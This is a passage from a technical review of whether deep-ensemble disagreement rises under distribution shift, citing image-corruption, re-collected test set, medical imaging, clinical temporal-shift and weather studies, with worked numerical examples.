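The normalised measure falls as accuracy falls, even though the networks' mistakes are unrelated in every row of the table. A fall in $d/(1-a)$ therefore doesn't show that the members have become more alike, nor does a rise in $d$ show that they have become more different. Comparing the observed disagreement with the table's value for the same accuracy is more informative.

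Disagreement may rise with error under at least some corruptions. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023) plots the error of a set of networks on foggy CIFAR-10 images against their error on undamaged ones, and does the same for the disagreement between pairs of networks. The two fitted lines coincide, so the networks' disagreement under fog can be used to estimate their error. The paper gives fog as an example, and other corruptions may behave differently.

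In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) measured disagreement separately for correctly and wrongly classified images, which removes the effect of there being more errors. They used ImageNet images with four other kinds of damage (water drops, lines, plasma patterns and checkerboards), each at one strength. Their score is zero when all three ensemble members predict the same class and grows as the votes spread out.

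Three networks of the same architecture were trained with a penalty for making similar predictions. Their disagreement score on correctly classified images rose from 0.10 on ordinary ImageNet to between 0.21 and 0.31 on the corrupted images. On wrongly classified images, it rose from 0.46 to between 0.59 and 0.69. An ensemble of three different architectures had higher scores, which also rose in both groups. Neither ensemble is a standard deep ensemble, whose members differ only in their random seed.

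Lines across an image may also make each member less sure of its prediction, which could by itself raise the disagreement score. Separating the two effects requires comparing images on which the members are equally unsure, as Abe and colleagues do.

A single network already reacts to corruption. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports how well one ordinary network's confidence separates corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. The area under the precision–recall curve rises from 56 at corruption intensity 1 to 75 at intensity 5. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, random ranking would score about 50. To justify training several networks, disagreement between them has to add something to what one network's confidence already detects.

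### Can disagreement fall when the damage is severe?

Disagreement does not necessarily keep rising as corruption gets more severe. Suppose heavy noise makes every network ignore the picture, so that each is right only 10% of the time on ten classes. If each network spreads its guesses evenly over the classes, two of them disagree on 90% of images. If each instead labels 80% of images "frog" and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, they disagree on only 36%, though the error is still 90%. Disagreement could therefore rise at moderate intensities and fall at severe ones, where the ensemble is least reliable.

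Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, define "wrong agreement" as the share of inputs on which two networks predict the same wrong class. They find that networks in the same low region of the training loss make the same mistakes more often than networks in different regions.

The error and disagreement rates set a minimum for how often two networks agree on the same wrong class. On undamaged CIFAR-100 images, Jiang and colleagues found that networks trained from different initial weights on only 10,000 examples were wrong on 68% and disagreed on 59%. Two such networks therefore agreed on 41% of the images, and both were right on at most 32%, so they agreed on a wrong class on at least 9%. In the "frog" example, the same calculation gives at least 54%.

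Noise is a natural place to look for collapse onto one class. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested 14 individual networks on CIFAR-10-C and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by more under noise than under any other kind of corruption, by 0.38 on average. Ensemble members that are confidently wrong could disagree sharply or all make the same mistake.

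In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, the ensemble was 16% accurate under the most severe Gaussian noise, with a calibration error of 0.27. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so the ensemble gave its chosen class an average probability of at most about 42%. That is far too low for all the members to have confidently picked the same class. However, these figures don't show whether the members disagreed or all had low confidence, possibly while still favoring the same class.

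A plot of disagreement by corruption type and intensity would answer the question. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such plot in which disagreement levels off or falls at the highest intensity. Papers tend to report accuracy at each intensity but disagreement only on uncorrupted images, as *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) does.

Only one recent study from that search tracked a deep ensemble's disagreement across graded levels of corruption, and it used brain scans. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained three networks with different random seeds to mark tumours in MRI images. They then degraded 271 held-out scans with noise, blur, contrast changes and a bias field, a gradual variation in brightness that scanners can produce. They measured disagreement as the ensemble variance of the predicted probabilities.

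Noise and contrast changes barely affected segmentation quality. Ensemble variance rose by about 23% under the strongest bias field and by about 31% under the strongest blur. A single network's uncertainty rose by only about 5% under the same bias field, while its calibration error grew by about 25%. Shet and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement is the more sensitive sign of a shift.

Part of that contrast arises because variance is a squared quantity. A 23% rise in variance is only an 11% rise in the typical distance between a member and the average, which is still about twice the rise in the single network's uncertainty. The rise in disagreement is also close to the rise in error. The single network's overlap with the correct segmentation fell from 0.900 to 0.882 under the bias field, so its shortfall from a perfect score of 1 grew by 18%.

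Two design choices limit how well the result shows that disagreement can serve as a warning without labels. Shet and colleagues calculated disagreement only in and around the region that either the prediction or the correct segmentation marked as tumour, and that region is unknown for a new scan. They also set the maximum severity by judging from sample images how much damage was reasonable. The experiment therefore covers mild degradation, where the networks still work well, and stops far short of the near-total failure that Gaussian noise causes on CIFAR-10-C.

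## New test sets, other hospitals and other cameras

A deployed classifier more often receives ordinary images that were collected a little differently, or at another site, than images deliberately damaged with software. Researchers have studied this kind of shift with re-collected test sets, satellite and wildlife photographs, medical images and a language task.

### Three re-collected test sets

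In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues released CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks (a common image classifier) classified 94.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 86.1% of the CIFAR-10.1 images, so its error rate was about 2.4 times as high on the new set.

CINIC-10, which uses ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels, is a bigger shift. The accuracy of an ensemble of VGG-11 networks, an older design, fell from 93.4% on CIFAR-10 to 67.9% on CINIC-10, so its error rate rose nearly fivefold.

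### Comparing images on which the members are equally unsure

Abe and colleagues trained five-member ensembles for each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Ensemble variance tended to be higher on the new test sets than on the original ones, so average disagreement rises under near shift. They then asked whether it rises more than one would expect from the members' own uncertainty.

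1. For every test image, calculate the ensemble variance and the average member uncertainty. For the latter they use the members' average $U$, the measure that pairs with ensemble variance.
2. Plot variance against average member uncertainty, separately for the original and the shifted images.
3. Fit a smooth curve to each plot. It gives the variance to expect at each level of average member uncertainty.
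4. Add up the differences between the two curves across the whole range of uncertainty, and divide by the sum of the original curve. The result is the percentage by which the shifted curve lies above the original one.
5. Pool the images, shuffle the labels that mark them as original or shifted, and refit the curves. Repeating this 100 times shows how large a gap arises by chance.

If the training data make the members agree only on familiar inputs, the curve for shifted data should lie above the original one at every level of uncertainty. Abe and colleagues found that the curves nearly coincide. The gap was about 1% for an ensemble of large networks on CINIC-10 and for an ensemble of AlexNets, a much older design, on ImageNetV2. Across the re-collected test sets, the gaps were a few percent at most or were not statistically significant. Results were similar when disagreement was measured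 by mutual information.

A "flat" result here means no gap between the curves. The average variance can still rise, as in the earlier example of the camera that blurs half its images. The invented numbers below show a case where the variance rises but there is no gap.

| Average member uncertainty | Variance, original images | Variance, shifted images | Share of original images | Share of shifted images |
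|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 85% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 10% | 22% |
| 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 5% | 18% |

The variances in the third column add up to only 1.5% more than those in the second, so variance barely changes in the matched comparison. But the average variance over all images rises from 0.013 to 0.029, because many more of the shifted images are in the uncertain rows. A monitor that tracks raw ensemble variance would therefore show more than double the value. The average member uncertainty also doubles, from 0.10 to 0.20. Abe and colleagues confirmed that the members became less certain on CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2, and they attribute the whole rise in raw variance to this.

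To check that their comparison could detect a rise in variance, they applied it to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty can be calculated exactly. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5 and tested it between −5 and 0. Its variance was much higher outside the training range, even at matched levels of noise. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble do not behave like samples from a true Bayesian posterior, and they advise caution about treating ensemble variance as a separate measure of missing knowledge.

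The summary figure is least sensitive when ensemble members confidently contradict each other, which is the case a user would most like to catch. This is because step 4 gives every level of uncertainty the same weight, although most images are at the confident end, where variance is small. If the variance of the shifted images in the top row of the table doubled to 0.010 and the other two rows matched the original values exactly, the gap would still be only 3.7%. It is some reassurance that, in the plots, the whole spread of variances at each level of uncertainty also looked alike on the original and the shifted images.

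The evidence that disagreement stays flat is also clearer for re-collected photographs than for corrupted ones. Some ensembles showed a sizeable gap on corrupted images, such as a DenseNet-169 ensemble under the strongest Gaussian noise, but these gaps were inconsistent across architectures and corruptions. Abe and colleagues gave more weight to the natural shifts.

Variance may mark images that a bigger network would handle better, rather than unfamiliar ones. Abe and colleagues measured how much a ResNet-18's Brier score improved on each image when they replaced it with an ensemble of four, and when they replaced it with one wider network of similar accuracy. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. This fits the theoretical link that Dern and colleagues found between ensemble variance and the effect of a larger network.

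### Agreement-on-the-line

The matched comparison leaves open whether disagreement follows accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studied this with hundreds of independently trained networks of many architectures. The study measured each network's accuracy, and the agreement between random pairs of networks (one minus their disagreement rate), on the original and shifted test sets. After a probit transform, accuracy on the shifted set was often a linear function of accuracy on the original set, as earlier work had found. Agreement followed nearly the same line.

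The table gives their fits. A slope of 1 and a bias of 0 would mean the shift changes nothing. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line explains. CIFAR-10.2 is another re-collected version of CIFAR-10. fMoW contains satellite images, Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

| Shifted data | Accuracy slope | Accuracy bias | Accuracy $R^2$ | Agreement slope | Agreement bias | Agreement $R^2$ |
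|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870 | −0.239 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766 | −0.266 | 0.974 |
| fMoW | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
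| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 |

If two networks disagree on 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, they agree on 95%, which the probit transform maps to 1.645. The agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 then gives $0.857\times1.645-0.205=1.205$, which corresponds to 88.6% agreement, or 11.4% disagreement. For a network with 5% error on the CIFAR-10 test images, the accuracy line gives $0.842\times1.645-0.216=1.169$, which corresponds to 87.9% accuracy, or 12.1% error. Disagreement and error both more than double, and they end up within one percentage point of each other.

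The CIFAR-10.1 line predicts a rise in disagreement for any pair of networks that agree on more than about 8% of the original images, which includes every pair anyone would use. The accuracy line also fits ensembles well. It predicts 86.7% for the ResNet-18 ensemble mentioned above, which scored 86.1%. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles generally lie on the same line as single networks, so an ensemble's accuracy on shifted data is what one would expect from its accuracy on the original data.

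The lines would follow easily if disagreement always equalled error, but Baek and colleagues found them for pairs that do not satisfy that equality, such as networks of different architectures or snapshots from a single training run. The useful fact is that the gap between agreement and accuracy carries over in a predictable way. Write $z$ for the probit transform, $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the accuracies of two networks on the original data, $G$ for their agreement there, and add a prime for the shifted data. If both lines have slope $a$ and the same bias, subtracting one from the other removes the bias:

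$$\frac{z(A'_1)+z(A'_2)}{2}=z(G')+a\left(\frac{z(A_1)+z(A_2)}{2}-z(G)\right).$$

Everything on the right can be calculated without labels for the shifted data. If agreement and accuracy are equal on the original data, the bracket is zero and the two should also be equal on the shifted data. Otherwise the bracket corrects for the difference.

For example, suppose two networks disagree on 5% of the CIFAR-10 images and each misclassifies 8%. The bracket is $1.405-1.645=-0.240$. On CIFAR-10.1 they disagree on 11.4%, so the formula gives $1.205-0.857\times0.240=0.999$, which corresponds to an error of 15.9%. The accuracy line gives 16.7%. Using the disagreement rate as the error rate would give 11.4%.

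Baek and colleagues turned this into a method for estimating accuracy. It fits the slope from the agreements, applies the equation above to every pair of networks, and solves the equations together. They compared it with taking agreement directly as accuracy, and with a method that needs only one network. The second method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of original images above it equals the network's accuracy on those images, and then uses the share of new images above the same threshold as the estimate. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points.

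| Shifted data | Line method | Confidence threshold | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

On the re-collected test sets and the satellite images, a single network's confidence does about as well as agreement within an ensemble, and on ImageNetV2 it does better. Under near shift, then, disagreement adds little information beyond a single network's uncertainty, which matches the flat curves of Abe and colleagues.

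On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line fits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, but it differs significantly from the accuracy line. By these fits, 5% disagreement on the original test set becomes 12.4% on CIFAR-10.2, while 5% error becomes 16.4%. A user with only unlabelled data could not detect this gap from the fit of the agreement line.

A standard deep ensemble also can't determine the line by itself. Its members have nearly the same accuracy and agree with each other about equally often, so their pairs form a tight cluster of points that a line of almost any slope would fit. Baek and colleagues needed networks of varying quality, and found they could get them with little extra compute by saving snapshots throughout a single training run. With that approach, the average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

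### Where the lines fail

Camelyon17 and iWildCam come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in real use. In Camelyon17, a network predicts whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the shifted test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data. In iWildCam, a network identifies the animal in a photograph, and the test photographs come from cameras at new locations.

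On Camelyon17, the agreement line has an $R^2$ of 0.226, so how often two networks agree on tissue from the training hospitals explains less than a quarter of the variation in how often they agree at the new hospital. The fitted line still predicts a rise in disagreement, for example from 5% on the original patches to about 24% on the new ones. But its slope is shallow, so pairs that disagree on 2% and 10% of the original patches would disagree on about 20% and 29% of the new ones, and individual pairs scatter widely around these values. Two ensembles that look equally good before deployment could therefore show very different rises in disagreement at the same new hospital.

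On iWildCam, the $R^2$ for agreement is 0.424, and the agreement and accuracy lines have different slopes. For a pair of models with 20% error and 20% disagreement on the original photographs, the fits would predict 40% disagreement and 29% error on the new cameras. Disagreement would therefore overstate the loss of accuracy on iWildCam, whereas it would understate it on CIFAR-10.2. Because the fits are so weak, these figures indicate only the direction of the mismatch.

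Because of these failures, someone who wants to know the accuracy at a new site can't convert disagreement into error. They can at least detect a poor fit without labels, because in the data of Baek and colleagues the accuracies were off the line whenever the agreements were. The line method still had an error of about 5 points on both datasets, and a hospital would probably want a better estimate.

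The Camelyon17 results are better evidence than those on the re-collected photographs that disagreement adds something to confidence. Using the networks' agreement as the estimate of their accuracy gave an average error of 6.8 points on Camelyon17, against 11.9 for the confidence threshold and 13.3 for average confidence. The networks were evidently far too confident about the new hospital's tissue, and comparing their predictions revealed some of that overconfidence. On iWildCam, average confidence did better, with an error of 4.5 points against 7.4 for agreement. Abe and colleagues did not test either dataset, so it is unknown whether their curves would stay flat across hospitals. The networks that Baek and colleagues compared also differ in architecture and training settings, so they probably disagree more than members that differ only in their random seed.

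Poor calibration may break the straight-line pattern for both agreement and accuracy. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* compares 19 image classifiers on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and finds that the pattern fades as the classifiers' calibration error grows. That would fit the overconfidence on Camelyon17, although the paper's experiments include no field data.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

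The lines describe large mixed collections of networks, but the members of a deep ensemble are much more alike. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied such networks across several fields in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These networks may still have learned different things, and new data can reveal the differences.

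They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and all scored close to 75.9%. They also fine-tuned a much larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times, and all 30 copies scored close to 86.2%. They then tested both groups on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that crowd workers took of household objects in unusual settings and positions. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

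| Networks | Disagreement on ImageNet | Disagreement on ImageNet, shared classes only | Disagreement on ObjectNet | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 50.9% | 75.9% | 25.9% |
| BiT | 6.4% | 9.4% | 25.3% | 86.2% | 52.0% |

Disagreement rose sharply in both groups. The third column is the fair baseline because it covers only the ImageNet classes shared with ObjectNet. That restriction alone raised ResNet-50 disagreement from 16.0% to 24.5%, because some classes are harder for networks than others. Against this baseline, disagreement on ObjectNet roughly doubled for ResNet-50 and rose 2.7-fold for BiT. Against the full ImageNet test set, the increases would be 3.2-fold and 4-fold. When monitoring a new site, a comparison with the whole original test set would be misleading in the same way if the site had a different mix of classes.

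Disagreement rose on ObjectNet, but so did the share of images on which two copies of a model give the same wrong answer. Disagreement can't detect those errors. By the calculation used earlier for CIFAR-100, that share is at least 23% for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, against at least 8% on ImageNet. For BiT, the minimum rises from 7% to 23%.

D'Amour and colleagues mostly measured how much accuracy varied between copies, rather than how often the copies disagreed. On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 copies differed in accuracy by only about 0.2 points, yet any two of them disagreed on half the images. A difference in accuracy does set a minimum for disagreement, because two networks disagree on every image that only one of them gets right. For example, two networks with accuracies of 40% and 70% must disagree on at least 30% of the images.

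This minimum matters for the most striking results of this kind, which come from language. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model has to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

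On ordinary MNLI test examples, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two runs gave different labels on 6.9% of the examples on average, less than the error rate of about 16%, because all the runs shared many mistakes. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 runs got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a dataset built to catch networks that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, so "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the runs. The best and worst runs must therefore disagree on at least 66% of them, although two typical runs disagreed on only 6.9% of ordinary examples.

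This is close to the ideal case for an ensemble. The training data did not determine whether a model would use the shortcut, some runs used it and others didn't, and the test examples showed the difference. However, the runs varied this much in only one of the six main categories of HANS, the one where the shortcut based on shared words gives the wrong answer. Accuracy was fairly consistent in the other five.

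The benefit of an ensemble also depends on which runs are in it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the 100 runs fall into two groups, in separate low regions of the training loss. The first group makes some use of sentence structure, and the second treats a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. Suppose that one run in five belonged to the first group. An ensemble of five random runs would contain no run from that group about a third of the time ($0.8^5=0.33$). All five members would then fail on the swapped sentences, and the user would see little disagreement.

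D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five separately pretrained versions of a larger BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times. Accuracy on the ordinary test again stayed within about a point, while accuracy on HANS again varied widely. Scores on the ordinary test barely predicted which runs would do well on HANS (a rank correlation of 0.07). Pretraining seeds mattered as well as fine-tuning seeds. Ensembles of language models are now usually fine-tuned from a single pretrained model, so they would miss the variation that comes from pretraining.

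### Retinal and skin images

D'Amour and colleagues also tested two medical systems, the first of which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies from different random starting weights and tested them on photographs from five types of camera, one of which was absent from the training data. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one.

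The copies' AUC varied more on the new camera's test set than on the standard one. Scores vary more by chance on a small test set, and the new camera's had 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. The difference was still significant after allowing for this (one-sided p = 0.007).

Two of the copies give more direct evidence of disagreement. Their calibration curves, which plot how often disease is present at each predicted probability, were nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one. Networks that gave the same probabilities to the same images would have the same curve, so these two must have given different probabilities on the new camera. A hospital could have noticed this without any diagnoses by comparing the networks' outputs, but it could not have told from the outputs alone which network to trust.

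The second system identifies skin conditions from photographs. D'Amour and colleagues again used ten copies, and compared their accuracy on patients with different skin types within a single test set. Accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than for the test set as a whole. Chance could explain this for most types, but probably not for type IV, a darker skin type with 798 images (p = 0.03). However, this was one of several types tested, and the group calls the result exploratory. This is a mild shift, in the patients rather than the equipment, and it would be easy to miss in an average over all patients.

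Neither medical experiment reports a disagreement rate, ensemble variance or mutual information. They show that copies of a network can behave differently on a new camera, but not how much disagreement would have risen at a hospital, or whether it would have risen more than each network's own uncertainty. Camelyon17 is a better guide to the size of the rise, which varied widely there between pairs of networks.

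## Data collected in later years

Even within one hospital, data shift over time because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Researchers study this with a temporal split, training on older records and testing on newer ones. The natural way to test whether disagreement rises is to train an ensemble once, leave it unchanged, and calculate its disagreement and error for each later month or year.

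A random split hides changes between years because it puts records from every year in both the training and the test data. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* hypothesizes that random splits made the results of earlier diagnostic studies look too good.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of yearbook photographs, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research paper titles, splits data by time in two ways. The fixed split uses a single date to separate training data from test data. For example, the satellite images from 2002 to 2015 are used for training and those from 2016 and 2017 for testing. In the streaming version, the model is updated at each date and tested on only the next few periods, as at a company that retrains often. In both versions, performance dropped by an average of 20% between the training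 years and later ones.

The figure for the training years comes from held-out records, usually 10% of the records from those years. Disagreement on later data should also be compared with disagreement on held-out records, because members agree more on examples they trained on than on new examples from the same years.

### When only the outcomes change

A shift over time can ruin a model's accuracy without affecting disagreement at all. Let $d(x)$ be the members' disagreement on an input $x$, by any of the measures above. Let $P_t(x)$ be the share of inputs in period $t$ that are equal to $x$, and $e_t(x)$ the error rate on those inputs. The averages for the period are

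$$\text{disagreement}_t=\sum_x P_t(x)\,d(x),\qquad \text{error}_t=\sum_x P_t(x)\,e_t(x).$$

The members do not change after training, so $d(x)$ is the same in every period. The error rate $e_t(x)$ can change, because the correct answer for the same input can change. If the input distribution stays the same, so does average disagreement, however much the error grows. This holds for any fixed ensemble, not only the very wide networks discussed earlier.

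Suppose three ensemble members predict risks of death of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 for a group of patients with identical records. The true risk is 0.20, so the ensemble's average is correct. Then the hospital changes how it treats these patients in a way the records don't capture, and the true risk doubles to 0.40.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 40% |
| Members' predictions | 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 |
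| Disagreement rate (all predict survival) | 0% | 0% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Total uncertainty (bits) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Brier score of the ensemble | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Among 1,000 such patients, the ensemble still predicts 200 deaths, but 400 occur. Adding members would not help, nor would using a single network's confidence instead, since that also depends only on the inputs. The hospital can discover the change only from the outcomes.

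### Changes in real records

Outcomes rarely change without some change in the inputs. Yao and colleagues describe a model that predicted flu cases from internet searches. It worked very well in 2008 but predicted twice the actual number of cases in 2013. Perhaps the same number of searches had come to mean fewer cases, but the searches themselves had probably changed too, and ensemble members could have disagreed about the new patterns.

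When an outcome becomes more or less common, the inputs usually change too, because patients with and without the outcome have different records. In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, for example, the share of infections that resisted all the drugs fell from 75.7% in 2020–2023 to 37.6% in 2024.

Such a change can raise or lower disagreement. Suppose two members disagree on 10% of the resistant infections and 20% of the others, and each kind of infection otherwise looks the same as before. The overall disagreement rate would rise from 12.4% to 16.2%. If they instead disagreed on 20% of the resistant infections and 10% of the others, it would fall from 17.6% to 13.8%. The direction depends on which group the members disagree on more often, and it gives little indication of whether the model is getting worse.

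The AUC of the model in this study fell from 0.924 in cross-validation on the earlier years to 0.586 on the 2024 data, where 0.5 is random guessing. The falling share of resistant infections can't explain this drop by itself, because AUC does not depend on that share. The relation between records and resistance may have changed, or the cross-validation may have been too optimistic. Only three of the model's inputs had shifted substantially, which would do little to raise disagreement. However, the 2024 data contain just 60 cases, and the 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.468 to 0.695.

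*Deep Kernel Learning for Mortality Prediction in the Face of Temporal Shift* (2022) trains on intensive-care records from 2001 to 2008 and tests on records from 2008 to 2012, after the hospital had switched to a new record system. A switch like this could make ensemble members disagree more even if the patients had not changed.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports a smaller difference for a sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 data and applied to patients from 2017–2019. Compared with its results on 2008–2010 patients, for every 100 intensive-care patients the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it.

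COVID-19 brought a much more abrupt change. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) reports that death rates in intensive care spiked several times during the pandemic. If the measurements of COVID-19 patients resembled those of earlier patients who were more likely to survive, a mortality model would have been in much the same position as the model in the worked example.

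### Disagreement on later weather

These clinical results concern accuracy, calibration and false alarms. Researchers have measured disagreement on later data much less often. A limited search found such measurements for three datasets: weather records, COVID-19 case counts in Germany, and the satellite images from later years on which Baek and colleagues found agreement-on-the-line. It found no study that trained a deep ensemble once and then reported its disagreement for each later period. The search did not specifically target studies from 2025 and 2026, so newer ones may exist.

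The most detailed evidence comes from *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), which used weather measurements from September 2018 to September 2019. The task was to predict either the temperature or one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation from 123 meteorological variables. The training data ran until 8 April 2019 and came from tropical, dry and mild climates. The shifted test data came from snowy and polar climates between 14 May and 8 July.

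Their main ensemble consisted of ten models with different random seeds, each a set of decision trees. They also trained a deep ensemble of FT-Transformers, which are neural networks for data in tables. Both ensembles did much worse on the shifted data. The trees' root mean squared error for temperature rose from 1.52 to 2.37 °C, and their accuracy on precipitation fell from 68.2% to 46.7%. For the FT-Transformers, the error rose from 1.51 to 2.24 °C and the accuracy fell from 68.6% to 48.0%.

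Malinin and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could identify the shifted records by calculating an AUC, the chance that a random shifted record has a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one. The table gives the AUC in percent, so 50 is no better than chance. Disagreement is the ensemble variance of the predicted temperatures or, for precipitation, mutual information.

| Ensemble | Task | AUC of total uncertainty | AUC of disagreement |
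|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Temperature | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| Decision trees | Precipitation | 66.8 | 83.4 |
| FT-Transformers | Temperature | 65.0 | 68.8 |
| FT-Transformers | Precipitation | 70.4 | 76.5 |

Disagreement therefore tended to be higher on the shifted records in all four cases, although an AUC doesn't show by how much. It also separated the two groups better than total uncertainty did. This differs from the results of Abe and colleagues on re-collected photographs, where disagreement was no higher than expected from the members' own uncertainty. If the same were true here, it would be surprising for disagreement to detect the shift so much better. Comparing records with equal member uncertainty would show whether it is, but the AUCs don't include this comparison. The advantage of disagreement is also much smaller for the neural networks (4 to 6 points) than for the trees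 (12 to 17 points).

Total uncertainty was better than disagreement at identifying bad predictions. Malinin and colleagues accepted predictions in order of increasing uncertainty and scored how well the accepted set matched the good predictions. A temperature prediction was good if its error was below one degree. On temperature, averaged over all shares of accepted predictions, the trees scored 52.4% with total uncertainty and 49.8% with disagreement. On precipitation, the gap was only about one point.

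Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, repeated the temperature test on a smaller mixture of in-distribution and shifted records, again with ten sets of trees. They also scored average member uncertainty by itself, which reached 49.5%, compared with 50.1% for disagreement and 52.2% for the two combined as total uncertainty. Disagreement therefore added a little information about errors beyond the members' own uncertainty.

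The ranking also depends on the score. Lakara and colleagues also measured how quickly the squared error fell as they replaced the least certain predictions with true values. On this score, a measure of disagreement that compares the members in pairs did slightly better than total uncertainty.

### Separating time from climate

The shifted weather records differ from the training data in both date and climate. Malinin and colleagues separated the two by adding more data to the training set. The table shows the tree ensemble's results on the same shifted records for each training set.

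| Training data | Shift that remains | Temperature error (°C) | Precipitation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | time and climate | 2.37 | 46.7% |
| Original plus other climates | time | 2.26 | 50.4% |
| Original plus other dates | climate | 2.16 | 50.2% |
| Original plus both | none | 2.04 | 53.0% |

Adding other dates reduced the temperature error by about twice as much as adding other climates, while the two had almost the same effect on precipitation. Even with both, the temperature error was far above the ensemble's 1.52 °C on in-distribution records. Well over half of the original gap remained for both temperature and precipitation. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from the shifted records being harder to predict, whatever the training data.

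This makes the disagreement results harder to interpret. Some of the extra disagreement might also have remained after the missing climates and dates were added to the training data, but Malinin and colleagues reported only errors, not disagreement, for these four training sets. The effect of time is mostly an effect of season, because the training data cover autumn and winter in the northern hemisphere and the test data late spring and early summer. An ensemble tested several years after its training data were collected may behave differently.

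### Forecasts of COVID-19 cases

*Combining graph neural networks and spatio-temporal disease models to improve the prediction* reports forecasts of weekly cases in Germany by district, age and gender at two points in the pandemic. The forecasts come partly from an ensemble of ten neural networks. One version of the model used data up to week 29 to predict week 30, when infections were low. The other used data up to week 43 to predict week 44, during the second wave.

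The spread of the ten predictions was generally larger in week 44. It also tracked the absolute error well, with a rank correlation of 0.76. However, both versions had just trained on data up to the week before, so neither was out of date.

The larger spread in week 44 may also just reflect larger predictions. If three members predict 9, 10 and 11 cases in summer and 90, 100 and 110 in autumn, the spread is ten times as large, but each member is still within 10% of the average. Dividing the spread by the average prediction would remove this effect. The same problem arises when forecasting any quantity that grows over time, such as sales or electricity demand.

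### Calibration in drug discovery

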